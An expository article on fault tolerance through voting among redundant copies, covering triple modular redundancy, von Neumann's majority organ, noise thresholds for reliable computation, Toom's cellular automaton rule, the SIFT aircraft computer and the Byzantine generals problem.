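# Voting among corrupted and uncorrupted copies of a system

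## What a vote among copies can and cannot do

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering concerned with keeping a system working after some of its parts stop working properly. One of its oldest methods is to run several instances of a system on the same job and act on the output that most of them produce. Engineers have used this method in circuits, aircraft computers, industrial controllers and computer networks, and researchers now study it in teams of AI agents. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease wrote that this was the only way they knew to build a reliable computer, apart from using intrinsically reliable parts.

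A *copy* is one instance of the system, which much of the literature calls a "replica" or "node". A *corrupted copy* no longer does what it should, whether because a chip burnt out, an intruder got in, or its behaviour drifted from what its builders intended. The *voting mechanism* collects the copies' outputs, compares them and produces one result. Engineers confusingly call this mechanism a "voter", although it counts the votes that the copies cast. A *quorum* is the number of matching votes required before a result counts. The *binding step* turns the result into action and prevents outvoted copies from acting on their own.

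### Two out of three

The simplest design, *triple modular redundancy*, has three copies, one voting mechanism and a quorum of two. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how much it improves reliability, with space and military computers in mind that nobody could repair while they ran.

Let r be the probability that one copy is right. Assume that the copies fail independently of one another and that the voting mechanism never fails. The system gives the right result if all three copies are right, which has probability r³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3r²(1 − r), because any of the three could be the odd one out. The reliability of the whole is the sum:

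R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

If three copies err independently and each is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right with probability 3 × 0.81 − 2 × 0.729 = 0.972, which cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If each copy is right 99% of the time, the vote cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The vote is wrong only when at least two copies fail at once, and the chance of that is roughly proportional to the square of a single copy's error rate when that rate is small.

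By the same formula, voting lowers reliability when each copy is right less than 50% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, R is 3 × 0.16 − 2 × 0.064 = 0.352, which is worse than one copy alone. Adding more copies lowers reliability further. Five copies at 40%, with a quorum of three, are right less than 32% of the time.

A machine that nobody repairs gets less reliable the longer it runs, and once its chance of still working drops below 50%, a majority vote among three copies is less reliable than a single copy. Under the standard assumption of a constant failure rate, a computer has a 37% chance of lasting as long as its own mean time to failure. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance falls to 31%. Lyons and Vanderkulk divided the same hypothetical computer into 60 modules, tripled each module and took a vote after each one, which raised the chance to 95%. Voting helped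 because each module was far more reliable than the whole machine, with a chance of working well above 50%.

All of these figures assume a perfect voting mechanism. A real one can fail, and then the copies' answers don't matter. If a single voting mechanism works with probability v, the overall reliability is v(3r² − 2r³), a formula that also appears in *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of university course notes. If three copies and the voting mechanism are each right 90% of the time, the overall reliability is 0.9 × 0.972, or about 87.5%, which is worse than one copy with no vote. Raising v to 0.99 increases it to 96.2%.

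The course notes give a floor of 8/9, or about 88.9%, for v, the reliability of the voting mechanism. Below that, a single copy is always the better choice. This floor is for copies that are right 75% of the time, the case where the requirement is lowest. For voting to help, v has to exceed 92.6% if the copies are right 90% of the time, and 99.03% if they are right 99% of the time. The whole system can never be more reliable than v, so voting can help only if the mechanism is more reliable than a copy. This is usually easy in hardware, because the mechanism is a small comparator circuit and the copies are entire computers. It is much harder when the votes are documents or plans, because the mechanism has to interpret them to determine whether they match.

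The designer also chooses the quorum, which is the number of copies that must agree. Suppose three copies answer yes or no, each is right 90% of the time, and the designer requires all three to agree. The vote then gives a wrong result 0.1% of the time, compared with 2.8% under a majority vote, but it gives no result 27% of the time. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does when it has no result. A *fail-safe* system is designed so that failure or disagreement leads to a harmless state, such as a shutdown. Many factories can stop, but an aircraft in flight has no harmless state to fall back on, so its designers need a vote that keeps producing answers.

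### Accidents and attacks

The formula describes accidental failures, because it treats r as a frequency and multiplies probabilities as if copies failed independently. An attacker breaks both assumptions by choosing which copies to corrupt and when, and will attack the voting mechanism instead if that is easier. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew this contrast in his *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001). A reliable program has to survive random errors on what Schneier called "Murphy's computer", while security engineers face what Anderson called "programming Satan's computer".

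Lamport and colleagues use signatures to show how malice changes the problem. In their example, each copy signs its messages with a number that the other copies can check. A copy that malfunctions at random has a one-in-N chance of producing another copy's signature, where N is the number of possible signatures, and the designer can make N as large as needed. If a "malicious intelligence" is operating the copy, it may try to forge signatures deliberately, so that probability no longer applies and the designer has a problem in cryptography.

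The field's standard vocabulary makes the same distinction. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define malicious faults as faults that someone introduces to cause harm, and call a malicious fault from outside the system an attack. They also concede that there is no accepted basis in probability theory for evaluating security against intentional faults. Without one, there is no trustworthy value of r to put into the formula.

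We can count corrupted copies instead of estimating how often they occur. In *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), the computer scientist Fred Schneider calls a system "t fault tolerant" if it meets its specification as long as no more than t of its components become faulty during the period of interest. If faulty copies may do anything at all, a majority vote needs 2t + 1 copies to survive t faults, provided that every sound copy processes the same requests in the same order. This count doesn't depend on how reliable the components are. It carries over fairly well to attacks, because an attacker has to corrupt more than t copies to defeat the vote.

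The effort an attack takes can also be roughly calculated. Suppose corrupting one copy takes an attacker effort c and corrupting the voting mechanism takes effort v. A system with a single copy and no vote takes effort c to corrupt. A system with three copies takes 2c or v, whichever is less. So the vote makes the attacker's job harder only if the voting mechanism is harder to corrupt than a copy, which is the condition that the reliability formula gave for accidents. But 2c is optimistic if the copies are identical, because a break-in that worked on one will probably work on the next with almost no extra effort, which brings the total back towards c.

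### Where a correct majority can still lose

Even if most of the copies start out sound, they can still lose because of a shared fault or a problem with the inputs, the voting mechanism, or the binding step.

A majority vote relies on the sound copies agreeing with one another, and they will agree only if they all work from the same data. Lamport and colleagues point out that two processors that read a clock while it is advancing may get different times. They add that running one wire to all the copies does not guarantee the same data either, since a faulty input device can send a marginal signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1. If there are three copies and the two sound ones disagree, the corrupted copy decides the result.

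A corrupted copy can also cause such a disagreement. A copy with a *Byzantine fault* may do anything, including send different messages to different copies, and Schneider allows for faulty copies that collude. Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that such faults can defeat any traditional three-processor scheme, although engineers had generally assumed that these schemes could tolerate one bad processor.

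A *common-mode fault* is one cause that corrupts several copies at once, such as a shared bug or a shared update channel. It removes the correct majority, so the vote produces the wrong answer. In the extreme case, where the copies only ever fail together, three copies that are each right 90% of the time are also right 90% of the time as a group, so the two extra copies add no accuracy. Avižienis and colleagues consider identical copies adequate against physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently. Against persistent design errors, they call for copies with separate designs, but only an experiment can show whether separately written programs fail independently.

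Schneider points out that a system with a single voter cannot be t fault tolerant, because the failure of that voter is enough to prevent the correct output. The usual remedy is to replicate the voter along with the device it drives, but then something has to combine the outputs of the replicated devices. Schneider calls this the "critical voter". It lies outside the computing system and has to be trusted. Avižienis and colleagues make the general point that fault tolerance is recursive, because the mechanisms that provide it also need protection from faults. John von Neumann's earlier answer was to build the voting mechanism out of faulty parts and use redundancy to make up for them.

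A single voting mechanism does no extra harm in one place, inside the program that receives the result. That program can collect the copies' answers and count them itself. Schneider has it wait for t + 1 identical answers from different copies, at least one of which must then come from a sound copy. If the program miscounts, it was already faulty, and a correct answer would not have helped it.

The binding step, which makes the result of a vote take effect, gets much less attention than voting does, perhaps because it happens automatically in a circuit, where the only wire that leads anywhere is the one leaving the voting mechanism. Elsewhere, the result of a vote is only information. A copy that has lost the vote but still controls a valve, holds a password or has its own outside connection can carry on as if it had won, and cutting it off may not be possible. Schneider gives the example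 of a hydraulic actuator, the device that pushes a control surface on a wing. A cutoff valve can disable a faulty actuator, but the valve might not work. Some systems can therefore survive only a fixed total number of actuator faults, however well the copies identify the faulty actuators.

### Ways to overpower a corrupted copy

The word "overpower" can describe several different mechanisms by which sound copies prevail over corrupted ones, and the cases that follow differ in which mechanism is involved.

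In the plainest sense, outvoting the corrupted copies means outnumbering them. The voting mechanism counts their votes, but there are too few to decide the result. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowing which copies are corrupted, but it works only if something makes the result binding.

Another way to make the vote binding is to override the minority physically. Schneider describes a wing flap with 2t + 1 actuators. When they disagree, the flap moves in the direction of the majority. A corrupted copy has no separately announced result to ignore, because the others decide the vote and enforce it in the same action, by pushing harder than it does.

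Outspending an attacker means making corruption require more money, computing power or time than the attacker has. This helps only against an opponent with limited resources, not against a fault such as a burnt-out chip, and it protects the system only as long as the defender's estimate of those resources remains correct.

The remaining way is to remove corrupted copies and restore them. *Recovery* means returning a copy to a known good state, whether or not anyone knows it to be corrupted. If two of five copies are corrupted, the sound copies still win the vote three to two, but one more fault would give the corrupted copies a majority. Removing the two corrupted copies first leaves three sound ones, and the system can then tolerate one more fault. If the two are repaired and added back, it can tolerate two. Schneider shows that a system which removes and replaces copies fast enough may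 tolerate an unlimited number of faults over its life, as long as sound copies are always in the majority.

When a system relies on voting alone, its output looks correct as long as two copies out of three agree, even if the third is corrupted. Avižienis and colleagues warn that this masking can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Practical systems therefore generally combine masking with error detection, so that someone notices when a copy keeps losing votes.

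Whatever removes corrupted copies can also fail. It might expel a sound copy or readmit a corrupted one, and when counting the majority, Schneider treats either mistake as a failure of the copy itself. If a single remover controls the removal of every copy, an attacker who takes it over can expel the sound ones without having to win a vote.

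## Von Neumann's majority organ: a voting mechanism built from faulty parts

A voting mechanism is usually more reliable than the copies because it is much smaller than they are. That advantage disappears when each copy is a single component, because the component that counts the votes then fails as often as the copies do. The mathematician John von Neumann studied this case in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of five lectures published in 1956. In his model, every component gives the wrong output with the same probability ε, independently of the others. He called the components "organs" because he had nerve cells in mind as well as vacuum tubes. Engineers now call them gates.

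Without correction, errors accumulate. Suppose a circuit stores one bit by passing it round a loop through a single gate. After s passes, the probability that the bit is still right exceeds 1/2 by only (1 − 2ε)ˢ/2. If ε is 1%, that probability is 57% after 100 passes and very close to 50% after a few hundred more. Any long chain of gates has the same problem.

Von Neumann also noticed that a circuit with a single output wire can't err less often than ε, because the last gate before that wire fails with probability ε.

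### What a faulty vote can correct

The *majority organ* is a gate with three input wires, and its output is the value that at least two of them carry. Suppose that all three ought to carry the same value and that each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. At least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, by the reasoning behind the formula for triple modular redundancy. The output is wrong if the gate works and most of its inputs are wrong, or if the gate fails and most of its inputs are right:

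η' = (1 − ε)(3η² − 2η³) + ε(1 − 3η² + 2η³) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Three independent versions of this output can feed another majority gate, and the step can be repeated. If ε is 0.01 and η starts at 0.1, the error falls to about 0.037 after one round, 0.014 after two and 0.011 after three, then settles at 0.0103.

The error probability settles at roughly ε + 3ε². The first term is the chance that the last gate fails, and the second is the chance that two of the three gates feeding it failed. Errors from earlier rounds have almost no effect on the result, so the chain can be any length.

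### Why the limit is one-sixth

The vote can increase the share of right answers only if the gates' failure rate ε is below 1/6. To derive this threshold, write the error as η = 1/2 − d, where the lead d is the amount by which the probability of a right answer exceeds 1/2. A perfect majority vote turns a lead of d into 1.5d − 2d³, and the gate's own noise then multiplies the result by 1 − 2ε. Each round therefore multiplies the lead by at most 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is also the slope of the recursion at η = 1/2. This factor exceeds 1 only when ε is below 1/6. If ε is above 1/6, the lead shrinks with each vote and the error drifts towards 50%, however good the inputs were. If ε is below 1/6, even a slight initial lead grows until the error reaches its stable level, which is about 10% for gates that fail 8% of the time.

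This argument covers one type of gate in one arrangement, so a different circuit might tolerate more noise. Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, ruled this out for *formulas* with three-input gates. Formulas are circuits in which the output of each gate feeds only one other gate. With three-input gates of any kind, they can compute every logical function reliably if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or more. "Reliably" here means only that the output is right more than half the time by some fixed margin.

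Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, found the exact noise limit for formulas whose gates have any odd number of inputs. It is 23.3% for five inputs and 27.1% for seven. For two-input gates the limit is 8.9%, which Evans and Pippenger (1998) proved for one common type of gate and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, extended to all of them. Circuits that reuse a gate's output in several places might tolerate more noise. For such circuits with three-input gates, the best upper limit that Evans and Schulman report is about 21%, which leaves a gap above the 1/6 limit for formulas.

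Hajek and Weller's positive result requires gates that are "reliably unreliable", meaning that they fail with a probability of exactly ε. The construction needs this because every input must have nearly the same known error rate. If ε is only an upper bound, which is all a manufacturer could promise, the guarantee they cite holds for ε up to 8.4%.

### Bundles of wires

Correcting a value is easier than computing with it. In a computation, a gate's inputs often should differ, and then one wrong input may make the output wrong. Von Neumann's first design therefore tripled the circuit at every step and alternated computing with voting. He could prove that it worked only for ε below 0.73%, and at that limit the output could be wrong 6% of the time. The design was also impractically large, since a computation 160 steps deep needed about 3¹⁶⁰ times as many gates, more than the estimated number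 of electrons in the universe.

His second design, *multiplexing*, replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same bit. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are on, it means "no". Anything in between counts as a malfunction. To combine two or three bundles, the circuit uses N gates side by side, each taking one wire from each bundle.

This step increases the error rate. Suppose three bundles go through majority gates. Two carry "yes", each with 5% of its wires wrong, and the third carries "no". An output wire is usually right only if both of its "yes" inputs are right, so nearly 10% of the output wires are wrong, which puts the result in the forbidden zone.

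A restoring step has to follow each computing step. The circuit splits every wire of the bundle into three branches, shuffles the branches, and feeds them in threes into a new row of majority gates. With perfect gates, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong comes out with 2.8% wrong. The shuffle is needed because three branches of the same wire always agree, so a gate that received all three would only copy that wire. The connections are fixed when the circuit is built, but they have to be scrambled enough that the three inputs of each gate err independently. Gács (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, describes a later version with several layers of majority gates. In that version, if fewer than 30% of the incoming wires are wrong, fewer than 10% of the outgoing wires are wrong, even when each gate fails 1% of the time.

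Von Neumann did his calculations for NAND gates, which have two inputs and give 0 only when both are 1. The design required ε to be below 1.07%. He then assumed an ε of 0.5% and calculated the probability that a bundle would malfunction in one operation. It was 2.7% with 1,000 wires, 4 in a million with 5,000, and 1.6 in 10 billion with 10,000. The probability falls so steeply because a malfunction requires hundreds of gates to fail together.

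Von Neumann's example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, it needed bundles of 14,000 wires. Making the bundles a quarter larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. But each bundle also needed three gates per wire, so the machine would have had about 42,000 times as many gates as an unprotected one. Von Neumann called this impractical with the technology of his day, though perhaps not for a brain. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was still unhappy, because the design needed better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

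### What reliability costs

The factor of 42,000 is specific to this design, but some redundancy is unavoidable. A circuit with more gates has more chances to malfunction, so it needs wider bundles. The chance of a malfunction falls exponentially with the width, so the width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of gates. Replacing a circuit of L perfect gates therefore takes a number of noisy gates proportional to L log L. Von Neumann argued for this informally, and Pippenger (1986), in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise*, credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with the rigorous proof.

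For some functions, such as parity (whether the number of 1s among the inputs is odd), no design can avoid the logarithm. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had published a proof of this too, but Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis, in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, found that it did not seem entirely correct and supplied another. However, Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, showed that for "almost all" functions the number of gates grows by at most a constant factor. This result is of limited help because almost all functions need a circuit whose size grows nearly exponentially with the number of inputs, even with perfect gates.

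Correction also takes time. In one scheme that Pippenger analysed, computing steps alternate with correcting steps, so the computation takes about twice as long. The scheme works if the gates are right at least 98.4% of the time. Nobody knew how close such schemes were to the best possible. According to Hajek and Weller, when gates fail once in a thousand operations, the known methods spent roughly 31% of all steps on correction, while the proved minimum was 0.2%.

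### Tripling the voting circuits

Engineers with better components could use a design with far fewer parts. In Lyons and Vanderkulk's computer, which is divided into modules with a vote after each one, every vote uses three voting circuits instead of one. Each circuit receives the outputs of all three copies of the previous module and passes its result to one copy of the next. A faulty voting circuit does no more harm than a faulty copy, because it spoils the input of only one copy, which the next vote then overrules.

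Assume that each voting circuit works with probability 99.9% and that the original computer has a 37% chance of surviving its mission. With 67 modules and tripled voting circuits, the chance of survival rises to 95%, using 3.2 times as much hardware. With only one voting circuit at each vote, the chance would be about 89%.

Lyons and Vanderkulk found the best result at about 1,000 modules, where the computer has a 98.8% chance of surviving. With only one voting circuit at each vote, that chance would be back at 37%, because any of the 1,000 circuits could bring the computer down. Using 1,000 modules takes six times the original hardware, and each module is no bigger than the voting circuit that feeds it. Dividing the computer further makes it less reliable.

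Tripling protects every vote except the last, where Schneider's "critical voter" must turn three results into one. Multiplexing also needs such a device, to read its bundle of 14,000 wires, and von Neumann's floor applies to that device. The practical answer is to devote more resources to it. *The Power of Heterogeneity in Near-Threshold* points out that in low-voltage chips, gates near the output have to be highly reliable, while those far from it can be less reliable if there is enough redundancy.

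### A memory in which every cell votes

Von Neumann also had to assume that his design's intricate wiring was immune to errors, as Gács notes in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*. A *cellular automaton* needs much simpler connections. It is a grid of identical cells, each of which repeatedly updates its state according to the states of a few neighbours. The question is whether such a grid can remember one bit, stored as all 0s or all 1s, when every cell sometimes updates incorrectly.

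If each cell follows the obvious rule of adopting the majority value among itself and its four neighbours, a square island of errors stays in place, as *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) explains. Even a cell at the corner of the island has two neighbours inside it, so with its own vote the erroneous value has a three-to-two majority. New faults can then add to the island.

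The mathematician Andrei Toom found a rule that works because it is asymmetric. Each cell takes the majority among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at the northeast corner of an island of wrong cells has two correct neighbours, so it flips back. That exposes the two cells next to it, which flip at the next step, and so on diagonally across the island. Without new faults, an island of n by n cells is gone after 2n − 1 steps. Toom proved that a sufficiently large grid keeps its bit despite constant noise if the noise is low enough. Until then, many had conjectured that every such noisy automaton must eventually lose all information about its initial state.

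*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) describes in detail a machine that computes as well as stores information. The machine runs m × m copies of one computation, arranged in a square. At every step, each copy first corrects its state by a vote with the copies to its north and east, then carries out the next step. On an infinite grid, any given cell is wrong with probability at most 96ε. On a finite grid, the whole machine can also fail. The probability of this grows in proportion to the running time, but for small enough ε it shrinks exponentially as m increases, so modest increases in width allow very long lifetimes.

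No central component counts the votes. The rule makes each local vote binding because the result overwrites the cell's own state, so an outvoted cell can no longer act on its old one. The system recovers at every step without having to identify which cells are wrong. Gács and Reif (1988) observe that any reliable machine made of unreliable parts needs something of this kind, since stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

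The error rates in these proofs are tiny. Gács's proof requires ε to be below about 3 in 10 trillion. For Toom's rule as a simple memory, *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours* (2022) raises the proved limit to at least 2.8 in a million. These are lower bounds, and the rule may tolerate far higher error rates.

Toom's theorem also assumes that all cells update at the same time, which in a real device requires a shared clock. *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) includes a shifted version of Toom's rule that is equivalent to the original when cells update together. When cells update at different times and the noise favours one value, the shifted version no longer erodes islands at a steady rate.

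### Faults that someone chooses

All of these results need faults to be scattered. Von Neumann called his own assumption of independence unrealistic, since a real gate may fail more often with some inputs than with others, or as it ages. The theorems about Toom's rule require less than full independence. *Self-stabilisation of cellular automata on tilings* (2021) requires that, for any k given places and times, the probability of faults at all of them is at most εᵏ. If ε is one in a million, the probability that two particular cells both fail in a given step must be at most one in a trillion. Cells may differ, and their faults may depend on what happened before, as long as clusters of faults remain this rare. A power surge that hits a whole row can easily break the condition.

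An attacker who chooses which inputs to corrupt can defeat layered majority voting with a small fraction of them. Suppose ten layers of perfect three-input majority gates reduce 59,049 inputs to a single output. If 40% of the inputs are wrong at random, the output is almost certain to be right. But an attacker needs to control only two of the three inputs to the final gate, two of the three inputs to each gate that produces those, and so on back through the layers. That takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of the original inputs, about 1.7% of the total. With a single majority count of all the inputs, the attacker would need more than half, but that count requires a big circuit, which the layers of small gates were meant to avoid.

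Toom's rule is just as vulnerable. Suppose an attacker holds 100 cells at the wrong value along a diagonal from northwest to southeast, on a 100 by 100 grid whose edges wrap around, as in Gács's finite machine. Every cell just southwest of the diagonal now has a wrong northern neighbour and a wrong eastern neighbour, so it flips. The error spreads to one more diagonal at each step, and after 99 steps all 10,000 cells are wrong, although the attacker has corrupted only 1% of them and the rest have followed the rule correctly. Even if the attacker then releases the 100 cells, the grid will preserve the wrong bit as reliably as it preserved the right one.

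## The SIFT aircraft computer and the Byzantine generals: copies that send conflicting messages

In von Neumann's model, every gate connected to a faulty gate's output wire reads the same wrong value. A faulty computer can do more harm because it can send different values to different recipients. Engineers at SRI, a research institute in California, ran into this problem in the 1970s while designing SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), an experimental aircraft computer for NASA.

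NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by having much less built-in stability, so their safety would depend on constant corrections from a computer. Goldberg, Green and colleagues (1984), in *Development and Analysis of the Software Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer*, give the goal as less than one chance in a billion of failure during a ten-hour flight. A single computer would fall far short of that goal because it would need several hundred chips, each with a one in ten million chance of failing in any hour, so the chance of losing at least one during the flight was a few in ten thousand.

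*SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a design with no central voting mechanism. Each computer writes its results into its own memory, which the others can read but not change. When a program needs a result as input, the computer running it usually reads copies from three different computers and uses the value that at least two of them share. A computer that makes a mistake in this comparison corrupts only its own results, which the others then outvote.

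SIFT also removes computers that keep losing votes. Each computer records the disagreements it sees, and a program called the global executive decides which computer to take out of service. This program runs in several copies, and its decisions go through a vote like any other result. It declares a computer faulty only if at least two others report it, so one faulty computer can't get a sound one removed.

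The designers did not settle how to make the aircraft's control surfaces follow the vote. Each computer had its own line to the aircraft's equipment, and Goldberg and colleagues left the outputs to be combined outside SIFT, for example by a vote at the actuators.

### Two sound copies, two majorities

Getting the same data to every non-faulty computer is hardest with sensor readings and clocks, where the computers must agree on a value before they can compute anything from it.

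Suppose three computers, A, B and C, each with its own sensor, must decide whether an aircraft's speed is above a certain limit. The true speed is so close to the limit that A's sensor gives "above" and B's gives "below", although both work properly. C is corrupted and sends "above" to A and "below" to B. A counts two votes to one for "above", while B counts two to one for "below".

Either answer would have been acceptable, since the speed was at the limit. The harm comes from A and B acting on opposite answers, even though both followed the rule correctly. A fault of this general kind caused the Space Shuttle's computers to disagree in 2008.

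A faulty clock can also give conflicting readings to different computers. SIFT's computers had to keep their clocks within about 50 microseconds of one another, and the traditional method was for each clock to read all the others and set itself to the median. Wensley and colleagues found that one faulty clock out of three can make this method fail. Suppose clock A is 10 microseconds ahead of clock B, and the faulty clock C appears to be 10 microseconds ahead of A when A reads it, but 10 microseconds behind B when B reads it. The median is then A's own time for A and B's own time for B, so neither adjusts, and they drift apart until the system fails.

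Conflicting messages can arise without an attacker. A clock that sends a badly degraded pulse may cause them, because two slightly different detectors can register the pulse at different times. Wensley and colleagues admitted that the worst case looked "unrealistically malicious", but they could not estimate its probability and, with a target failure probability of one in a billion, were unwilling to ignore it. Pease and colleagues wrote that SIFT's designers had at first "naively assumed" that some simple majority scheme would be enough.

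### Why three copies can't agree

A and B can tell each other what they received from C, but this doesn't show A which copy is faulty. A received "above" from C and B reports receiving "below", so either C sent conflicting values or B is misreporting what it received.

Lamport and colleagues presented this as a story about generals camped around an enemy city, some of whom may be traitors. Lamport explained in a later note on the paper that a story was the best way to draw attention to a problem. The generals were originally Albanian, until Jack Goldberg, who also worked on SIFT, pointed out that Albanians might object.

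In the story, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants, who can also send messages to one another. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The messages are "oral", which means a traitor can put anything in them, including a false account of what someone else said. But every message sent arrives, and the recipient knows who sent it and notices if an expected message is missing.

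With a commander and two lieutenants, one traitor is enough to make a solution impossible. Consider three situations:

1. A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has to attack, because the commander is loyal.
2. A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to retreat. Lieutenant 1 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 2 that the order was to attack. Lieutenant 2 has to retreat.
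3. A traitorous commander orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants are loyal, and each truthfully tells the other what the order was.

In situation 3, Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages as in situation 1, so he must attack. Lieutenant 2 receives the same messages as in situation 2, so he must retreat. Two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things. This breaks the first condition, so any rule that works in the first two situations fails in the third.

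Pease and colleagues proved that three copies can't solve the problem even if they exchange an unlimited number of messages, because the corrupted copy can keep up a consistent story with each of the other two. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn them not to trust the informal version. They had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, and knew of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning was more likely to lead to errors.

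Clocks only need to agree approximately, but approximate agreement is just as hard as exact agreement. Suppose a method always got two loyal lieutenants to settle on attack times within ten minutes of each other, and within ten minutes of a loyal commander's order. The commander could then send "1:00" to mean attack and "2:00" to mean retreat. A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. This would solve the original problem, which has no solution, so no such method exists.

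The result for three copies extends to larger groups. Let f be the number of corrupted copies that a system has to tolerate, and suppose a method worked for 3f copies. Three computers could then each simulate a different group of f copies. If one computer were corrupted, at most f simulated copies would be corrupted, so the method would still work and the three computers could reach agreement. But three computers can't reach agreement when one of them is corrupted, so no such method exists. A system therefore needs at least 3f + 1 copies, or four to tolerate one corrupted copy, seven to tolerate two, and ten to tolerate three.

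That is f more copies than a majority vote on results requires, and the extra copies are needed to get the same input to all the uncorrupted ones.

### How four copies do it

Lamport and colleagues' method for four copies takes two rounds. The sender sends its value to the three receivers, then each receiver relays the value it received to the other two. Every receiver then has three reports, one direct and two relayed, and uses the majority value. If no two reports match, it uses a default value set in advance for all the copies.

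Suppose D is corrupted and A sends a speed reading of 250 to B, C and D. D relays the reading to B as 300 and to C as 200. B then has 250 from A, 250 from C and 300 from D, while C has 250 from A, 250 from B and 200 from D. Both take the majority value, 250, which is what A sent.

Now suppose A is the corrupted copy and sends 250 to B and C but 300 to D. All three receivers are sound and relay what they received, so each has two reports of 250 and one of 300. They all settle on 250, including D, which received 300 directly. If A had sent three different values, they would have found no majority and used the default.

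The receivers don't need to work out which copy is corrupted. With only three copies, each of the two receivers would have one direct report and one relayed report, and two conflicting reports have no majority.

To vote on a sensor reading, each of the four copies takes a turn as the sender. The sound copies then all hold the same list of four values, so any fixed rule applied to that list gives them the same answer. In SIFT's clock method, each computer builds a list of clock values the same way, discards any value that is not close to at least two others, and sets its clock to the median of the rest.

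Tolerating more faults takes more rounds, because a corrupted receiver can also relay conflicting values, so the copies have to pass on what was relayed to them. The method needs f + 1 rounds to tolerate f faults, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that no method can guarantee agreement in fewer. The number of messages grows much faster. If each report travels separately, distributing one sender's value takes 9 messages among four copies, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten. Copies can combine messages to reduce this, but Lamport and colleagues thought that the problem inherently required a lot of time and many messages.

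The method also depends on detecting missing messages. For a copy to stop waiting at the right time, there must be a limit on how long messages take, and the copies' clocks must roughly agree. Keeping the clocks in agreement is as hard as the generals' problem.

SRI built SIFT and delivered it to NASA's Langley Research Center, where it ran for years, according to SRI's *Software implemented fault tolerance*. It performed all its intended functions in its test environment, but only after a special team had spent five weeks finding faults in the hardware and software. Goldberg and colleagues report that this search used up the effort they had set aside for systematically injecting faults and observing the response. A computer program checked a proof of the main steps from SIFT's specification to its code, so the case for SIFT's reliability rests much more on mathematics than on measurement.

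Aircraft builders learned of the problem slowly. In a note on the paper by Pease and colleagues, Lamport recalled hearing in 1997 from a former Boeing employee who had come across the work in 1986. Boeing's passenger-plane designers then took it into account. According to the former employee, those working on military aircraft and the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand it.

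### What signatures change

The impossibility argument relies on a traitor's ability to misreport what someone else said. Suppose instead that every general signs messages with a signature that nobody can forge and everybody can check. In situation 1, Lieutenant 2 can no longer claim that the commander ordered a retreat, because that would require a retreat order signed by the commander. In situation 3, the lieutenants exchange the two orders and both see that the commander signed "attack" and "retreat". They then know the commander is a traitor, and both can apply the same rule for that case, such as retreating.

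With signatures, three copies can agree on an order despite one traitor. Lamport and colleagues' signed method works for any number of traitors, but a majority vote on results still needs more sound copies than corrupted ones. To tolerate f corrupted copies, a whole system therefore needs 2f + 1 copies with signatures, instead of 3f + 1 without them.

Against accidental faults, the signatures can be very simple. Each copy could multiply its message by a secret odd number and keep only the last few binary digits. Lamport later complained that most people had missed this point. They ruled out signatures because real cryptography took a lot of computation, and used 3f + 1 copies where 2f + 1 would have been enough.

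Lieutenants still have to exchange messages when orders are signed. If a commander signs both "attack" and "retreat", the loyal lieutenants can detect the treachery only if they see both orders. A traitorous lieutenant working with the commander might hold back the second order and show it to only one loyal lieutenant at the last moment. To prevent this, each lieutenant who passes on an order adds a signature, and orders that arrive in later rounds must have more signatures. An order that arrives in round f + 1 must have f + 1 signatures. With at most f traitors, at least one of those signatures belongs to a loyal general who has already sent the order to everyone else.

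Copies can also disagree about whether a message is genuine. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), replace most signatures with sets of codes that are faster to compute, each of which only one recipient can check. A corrupted client can attach correct codes for some copies and wrong ones for others, so that some accept the request and others reject it. In their system, a copy therefore also accepts a request if f + 1 copies have confirmed it, because at least one of those must be uncorrupted.

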